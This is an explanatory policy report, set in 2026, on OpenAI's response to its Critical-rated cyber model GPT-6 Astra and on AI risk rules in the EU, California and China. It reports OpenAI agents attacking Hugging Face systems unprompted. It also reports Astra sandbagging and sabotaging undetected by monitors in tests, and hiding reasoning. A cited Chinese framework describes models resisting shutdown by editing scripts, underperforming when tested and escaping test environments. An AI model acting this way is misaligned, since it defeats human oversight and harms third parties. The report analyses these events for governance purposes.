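| 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol; also found and used two zero-days | Few flaws, all in one program |
| Attack on a hardened browser, led by experts | Ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file | One target |
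| Attack on a hardened operating system, led by experts | Combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control | One target |

The last two tests are the most convincing because Astra had to find flaws that nobody had reported. By comparison, the perfect score on ExploitBench reveals little, since a model could get it partly from memory. On ExploitGym, a harder test, Astra scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

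But a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have read its own definition cautiously. Outsiders can't tell which. A cautious reading makes sense for a threshold like this, for the same reason that OpenAI acted in August before it was sure.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

The framework calls for extreme caution with any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, even without proof. It also calls for work on safeguards to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Because OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, a strong early result could only increase concern.

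Waiting would also have been dangerous. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating. If it had changed nothing in the meantime, its staff would have worked under the old controls while training and testing a model that was in fact Critical.

A rough calculation shows how little certainty a company needs. Let *p* be the chance that the model is Critical, *r* the amount by which precautions lower the chance of a severe attack if it is, *L* the cost of such an attack and *C* the cost of the precautions. The precautions are worth taking if

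*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the delay costs $1 billion and an attack would cost $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm. If *p* is only 10 per cent, the precautions pay off as long as *r* is above 5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the answer would be similar for any modest delay and any attack on this scale.

The same reasoning could justify stopping work on almost any capable model, since a company can rarely rule anything out. The argument is persuasive here because Astra's results had raised *p* well above the usual level of doubt. The harms of delay also include attacks that defenders could have prevented with Astra's help. That is a good reason to keep a delay short and give defenders early access, but not to skip the precautions.

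Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Those safeguards mainly affected the public release and the security of the weights, whereas OpenAI also had to change how its own researchers worked.

### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, before the first finding about Astra, OpenAI's agents, without being told to, attacked computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's decisions over the following weeks were responses to both the attack and the finding.

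| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; stopped work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause; still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused |
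| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explained that the company had slowed down to secure the environments in which it trains and tests models, and to gather stronger evidence that the models behaved as intended. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale. The run it restarted on 28 August appears to be the large one it had put on hold, although it continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

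The new security rules require stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI designed its network controls so that an intruder who breaks into one system can't use it alone to reach the internet or the rest of the network. Work with Astra had to meet the strictest rules, and much of it was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which was sensible because the people studying Astra's behaviour would otherwise have had to wait alongside those making it more capable. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models that use tools, and estimated that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

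The pause lasted only two weeks and covered only some training, but OpenAI kept several kinds of work on hold for longer and said the cost and the delays to its research were great. It gave no figures except the one for monitoring, so outsiders can't compare what it gave up with Anthropic's six-week delay.

### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to give businesses time to fix weaknesses.

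The ordinary version can help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but it blocks requests to write exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity abilities and planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests.

OpenAI admitted that these limits would stop some legitimate work. Agencies and companies need to find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes. The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

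In tests with jailbreaks meant to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own training. OpenAI also has separate filters, so a smaller share should succeed against the finished product. But an attacker can keep trying, and would need only one working exploit for an important system.

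OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the assigned task, which was very difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but Astra may behave differently in situations its training did not prepare it for. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to the model's training and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

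Astra's written reasoning is also harder to check than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. But the monitors were one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it judged Astra safe enough to release, so it was releasing a more dangerous model as one of its safeguards became weaker.

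### The revision that had not appeared

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's rating in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 version. A few months before that announcement, in a post about a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

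OpenAI had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework so that it would cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was still working on it on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI published guidelines for such documents and wrote that it was developing a framework to "codify these practices".

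OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, though it lists a new security product, GPT-6 Cyber. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release.

OpenAI has good reasons not to hurry a new rule. It learned a lot about its security in August, and a rule written the same week might have been poor. But in the meantime it has been making decisions about Critical models under a document that describes safeguards in detail only for High ones.

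### Did the framework work?

The case in its favour is strong. OpenAI defined the danger before it had a model that posed it, and its tests detected the danger before release. The company told the public within a day, although it had commercial reasons to keep quiet about a forthcoming product. It then restricted work on the model and withheld the model's most dangerous abilities from most customers. Without a threshold, managers would have had to argue about what counted as too dangerous with a finished model ready for release.

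The clearest objection is that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI itself links the two. The models involved had not reached Critical, since Astra was the first to do so, yet they attacked another company's computers. Models inside OpenAI's own laboratories were therefore dangerous before its strictest rules applied. The framework is, however, meant to prevent far greater harm than this incident caused, and it already required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for High models in large-scale internal use. Still, a company that waits until a model reaches Critical before tightening its research security may act too late.

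The threshold still made a difference of its own. The finding on 7 August led OpenAI to impose stricter controls on Astra, and the Critical rating led it to limit who could use the model's hacking abilities. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have held back its largest run without the incident, because the company cited both the finding and the incident as reasons.

Another objection is that OpenAI judged itself. Its leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice and can make decisions without it. OpenAI also wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but OpenAI had published no such standard beforehand. It could argue that the August security rules were that standard, but without earlier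 publication, outsiders could not check whether the safeguards met it or whether OpenAI had set it at a level it could reach by September.

OpenAI planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra, and it has since agreed to admit outside assessors. These steps help, but under the framework neither group can stop a release. In October, OpenAI itself called for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments, in its policy proposals *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

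The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagree about who inside the company was doing this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first finding on Astra. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

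Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects. This arrangement may bring more expertise to each risk, and the Safety Advisory Group has the formal duty to assess models in any case. But some risks span several subjects. For example, a model that speeds up AI research may also produce a successor that is better at hacking, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing the connection.

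## Legal duties to reassess in the EU and California

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, so the company could put off revising it after Astra without breaking any law. The EU and California have made some reassessment compulsory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to keep assessing them, and California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026. Unlike the EU's ban on nudification tools, which forbids a particular result, these duties mostly require a process, and companies write many of the detailed rules themselves.

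### The EU's duties

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

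These duties are too general to show a company what to do on a given day, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on systemic risk.

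The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow this chapter. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 mark within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

### The assessment cycle

Before releasing a model in the EU, a company that follows the Code carries out a full assessment:

1. **Identify the risks.** Every company has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It also has to look for others, such as harm to public mental health, and write scenarios of how each could come about.
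2. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, gathers outside evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Its testers have to match the effort of likely attackers and use the tools that customers are expected to use.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, which are much like the capability thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails.
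4. **Act if they are not.** The company adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then starts again from the first step.

A company must normally have outside evaluators test the model too. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

After release, the company has to monitor the model, for example by collecting users' reports, paying people who find flaws, and watching online forums for signs of misuse. It also has to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

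### When a company has to assess again

A full assessment is slow, so the Code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The company chooses these points and must justify them. They can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much computing power the model uses to answer, or which tools it can use.

The company submits the results of a full assessment to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. There it explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. The list is valuable because the company has to write its own triggers for reassessment before it has a commercial reason to overlook them.

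The company has to reassess the model and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its reasoning. The Code gives these examples:

- one of the listed conditions has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed
- people are using the model in a very different way
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
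- the original tests turn out to be misleading, or much better ones now exist

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish this work before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. The company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model will replace them within a month, or they are no riskier than a model it has already assessed.

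The company sets out its methods and tiers in a separate document, its Framework. It must review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or staff aren't following it. The review covers any breaches and the next year's models. Each update must include a version number, a date and reasons, and the company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

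Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines, which run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

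The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, its successor, SB 53, dropped the requirements that developers undergo yearly outside audits, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely. The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

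SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, serious crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

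A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic already kept a public log of this kind voluntarily.

When a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. Covering internal use is important because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside the company.

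California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and most kinds require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable in California, whereas the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

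SB 53 also provides for its own revision. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. This resembles what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, although the department reviews only the definitions and legislators don't have to act on its advice.

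| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| New assessment or report | Before release; before a deliberate material change; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | By the release of a new or substantially modified model; every three months for internal use, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Review of the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | At least once a year |
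| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, changes with reasons, and summaries of risk assessments, with some redactions |
| What only officials see | Nearly unredacted frameworks and reports; incident reports | Incident reports; summaries on internal use |
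| Enforcement | The Commission can demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |

### A new tool for a released model

Suppose a company released a model in January after rating it in the middle of three tiers for cyberattack risk. In June, the company plans to let customers connect the model to a program that runs and debugs software. The model's weights haven't changed, but with this tool the model can write working attacks on 45 of 100 known flaws, up from 15 without it.

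The Code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require a new assessment. Because the company is making the change deliberately, it has to finish a full assessment before it offers the tool in the EU. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which would delay the launch by about a month unless the company started early. If the tests put the model too close to the top tier, the company could limit the tool to vetted security professionals, add a filter and test again. The company would normally send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of giving final approval.

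In California, the company has to publish a new report only if a model with a new tool counts as "substantially modified". SB 53 lets the company decide this, but its framework has to explain how it decides. If the company counts large gains in ability, it has to publish a summary of its new assessment by the launch. If it counts only further training, it doesn't have to publish a new report, even though the model's success rate has tripled.

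If a customer connects the tool instead, the company may find out only through monitoring. The Code would then require it to update its report within a reasonable time. SB 53 has no specific rule for this case, so the company would have to reassess only if its own framework required it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for meeting these duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is both OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top two cyberattack tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. The higher of these refers to a "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI would have to account for the new tool in the example.

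OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for this risk after release. The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks, so OpenAI does not meet this requirement unless the full version it sends to the AI Office includes them.

OpenAI also worded several duties more loosely than the Code does.

| Duty | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
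|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests at trigger points | The company "will" carry them out | OpenAI "may from time to time" carry them out |
| Six-monthly report | Update it unless abilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged, or another exception applies | Decide whether to update it; not needed if abilities haven't materially changed |
| Examples of changes that require an update | Include access to additional tools | Include further training and riskier integrations, but don't mention tools |

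These differences may not matter much in the EU, where OpenAI must comply with the AI Act whatever its summary contains. They matter more in California, because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, and a company that has written only that it "may" do something can hardly break its framework by not doing it.

The framework's last chapter lets OpenAI's safety, security, legal and executive leaders propose updates. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", though the chapter doesn't require either to approve them. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

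The legal department also decides what the yearly review takes into account, such as new laws, abilities, safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Lawyers are well placed to judge whether the framework still complies with the law, but less well placed to judge whether a new kind of test has made a tier obsolete. The chapter would be stronger if a serious incident automatically started a review.

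OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside the framework it adopted under SB 53. Having two documents weakens the law, because the penalty for breaking a framework applies only to the one adopted under SB 53. A company can put its more ambitious promises in a separate document, where the main legal limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no risk tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version or Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. The complaint is weak on cyberattacks, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which has nearly the same definition as the top tier. It is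 stronger on loss of control, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a company makes under its official framework, and loss of control is not a category in the Preparedness Framework.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission (2025) lists the Code's signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but it still has to comply with the Act.

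The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now test models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received requests about safety or copyright (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

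The attack on Hugging Face put the Commission under pressure to act. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it appears to have neither taken any of these steps nor fined any provider under these powers.

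California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the company. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

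In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, and Johnson mentions no claim under SB 53. California's largest case about a loss of control over AI therefore seems to rest on older, more general law.

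The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*). In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The promise to hire auditors goes further than SB 53, but the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

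### Paperwork and self-imposed limits

OpenAI's vague wording and the missing risk tiers give some support to the objection that these duties will produce documents rather than safer models. But the Code requires more than general assurances. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. CSET considers the Code's requirements far stricter than industry practice at the time. Publication also helps outsiders, since the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's system cards with the company's framework only because OpenAI had published both.

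Reports are useful only if someone has time to read them, and reports as long as Anthropic's take time to check. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each provider that received a request for information. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. Hiring more experts would probably improve safety more than adding reporting duties.

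Brookings, a US research organisation, describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. This is reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but the law's narrow definition of an incident limits how much evidence the state will collect. A near miss can reveal as much about a weak safeguard as an accident does, but SB 53 does not generally require developers to report near misses.

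The more serious objection is that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers describes this as part of the Code's design, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Precise promises therefore expose a company to greater legal risk than vague ones.

California's penalties are also small. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. If delaying a launch by a month would cost the company $20 million, the California penalty alone would give it little reason to wait.

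The Code limits a company's discretion more. Tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above the model's current level, and the company must justify them to a regulator that can order a model off the market. Two companies could still set different tiers and release equally dangerous models, one with strong safeguards and the other with weak ones.

Regulators could set the limits themselves, but they know less about the models than the developers do, and fixed limits might soon be outdated. A better option would be a common minimum for each compulsory risk, which the AI Office would review regularly and companies could exceed. This looks feasible for biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic and OpenAI already use similar thresholds. It would be harder for loss of control, because OpenAI still describes most of its tiers for that risk as exploratory.

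## China's rules for testing and retesting generative AI

China's national standard lists the risks, sets minimum numbers of test questions and fixes the pass marks, whereas the EU and Californian rules let companies choose most of their own risk limits. Most of the standard's tests concern what a chatbot writes, and they barely cover severe risks such as cyberattacks.

The Chinese system has two layers. The first is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, and the safety standard that companies use when they register a service. The second is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document now in its third version. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, is responsible for both the standard and the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the committee as China's most influential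 AI standards body.

### Registering a service

The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, according to Out-Law's *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers*. Article 17 provides for a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that TC260 later set the criteria for it. TC260 published them in February 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A company can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else, and it submits the report when it registers. If it does the assessment itself, three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the manager responsible for safety and the manager responsible for legality.

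A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means it is recommended, not compulsory, but in practice it carries more weight than a recommendation because its stated purposes include supporting registration. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, which probably made the tests more practical but also gave the companies influence over the criteria used to judge their own services.

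### The 31 risks and the question banks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, in every language and medium the service supports. The last column shows the number of risks in each group multiplied by the minimum number of questions per risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
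| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in services that need higher safety | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870 questions.

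It also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. It must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that avoided Chinese history altogether would fail.

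Companies must also test their training data. They must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first four groups in the table. People then check at least 4,000 items from the data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they use to filter data and check answers.

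### A pass-or-fail example

For the final test, the company draws random samples from the three question banks. People grade at least 1,000 questions and software grades at least another 1,000, plus 300 from each of the smaller banks. The model has to meet every pass mark. The table shows a hypothetical company that fails, makes its model less cautious and tries again.

| Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
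|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers graded by people | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 answers graded by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| 300 questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 285 (95%) | 288 (96%) | 282 (94%) |
| 300 questions the model should answer | Refuses at most 15 (5%) | 21 (7%) | 12 (4%) |
| Result | | Fail | Fail |

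The first model refuses too many harmless questions, and the second answers too many harmful ones. Making a model more or less cautious overall only exchanges one failure for the other. To pass, the company has to make the model better at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any separate filter removes the bad ones. The test questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users should get bad answers far less than 10 per cent of the time.

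The averaging is a bigger weakness. Privacy could account for only 20 of the 2,000 questions, or about 10 in a sample of 1,000. A model that exposed personal information in all 10 answers would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably if it did well on the rest.

Chance also affects the results of a 300-question sample. A model that refuses 93 per cent of the questions it should refuse falls short of the standard but would still pass that part of the test about one time in ten. If the company drew five separate samples and reported only the best, the model's chance of passing would rise to about four in ten. A company that writes the questions, draws the sample and grades the answers could do this without outsiders noticing.

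### How often companies have to retest

The standard calls for new test questions at least once a month and new keywords at least once a week. These updates help keep the tests current and let a company add a new jailbreak or political controversy within weeks.

The 2024 document recommended a minimum size for the bank and a monthly update, but missing either could not affect the overall result. Its firm requirement was to update the bank "in a timely manner". The 2025 standard puts both figures in an appendix marked "for reference". Neither document sets a minimum number of new questions, so replacing a few might be enough.

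Refreshing the questions is also separate from running the full test, for which the standard sets no interval. Companies must monitor their services regularly and have a procedure for reassessing a model after an "important" update, and assessors check for a record of each reassessment. But the standard does not define "important", just as California's law does not define "substantially modified".

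Training can weaken the test further. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test. The best evidence would therefore come from questions written after training ended.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 published its guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), on 9 September 2024, and released new versions on 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. The framework covers all of AI, including dangers the registration test leaves out.

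| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk categories | Flaws in the technology; risks in its use | More detail, and more attention to wider effects such as job losses | Separate entries for agents and for robots and other physical AI |
| Loss of control | An extreme possibility | A growing concern | A guiding principle, with reported cases |
| Open-weight models | Less prominent | Growing concern about misuse | Safeguards that users can remove; conduct to avoid when downloading and using models |
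| Risk grading | No grading principles | Grading principles added | Grades based on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 framework as more like a declaration of goals, and attributes its quick revision to the arrival of AI agents and of small open models that almost anyone could run. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the changes mostly as finer detail within the same structure.

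The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more specific about loss of control. It cites reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, in some cases by changing the shutdown script. Other models in these reports detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. The last case resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two months earlier, although the passage names no company. TC260 also asks whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control.

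Its treatment of open-weight models is fairly balanced. Users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy, while a closed model's safeguards are hard for outsiders to check and users cannot adjust them. This matters a great deal in China, where leading developers publish their weights. Moonshot AI, for example, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. The registration test applies to services offered to the public, so it does not cover someone who downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and uses it privately.

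Grading matches safeguards to the level of risk. A translation tool in one small museum should rank low under TC260's three measures, while a highly autonomous agent that controls equipment in many factories should rank high and need much stronger protection.

### Agile governance

One of the framework's principles is agile governance, which means tracking how AI develops, responding quickly to new risks and adjusting the measures against them. The framework's yearly revisions are good evidence that TC260 takes this principle seriously. By comparison, NIST has not revised its July 2024 list of generative AI risks.

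However, the layer that changes quickly is only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. Companies that follow it may also win customers' trust. A longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), adds that version 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Since the framework is guidance, these prohibitions have no legal force unless another rule supports them.

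The registration test has changed much less, although it is the test most likely to affect whether a service can open to the public. The 2025 standard kept the 2024 document's 31 risks, minimum of 2,000 questions and pass marks, even though AI agents had become far more capable in between. Stable numbers make it easier for companies to plan and for regulators to compare results.

### What Chinese developers disclose

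A company sends its assessment report to the regulator. The standard also requires it to tell users about the service's limitations and the personal information it collects, but does not require it to publish its test results. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from these disclosures how often services fail, which risks cause the most trouble, or whether companies retest after updates.

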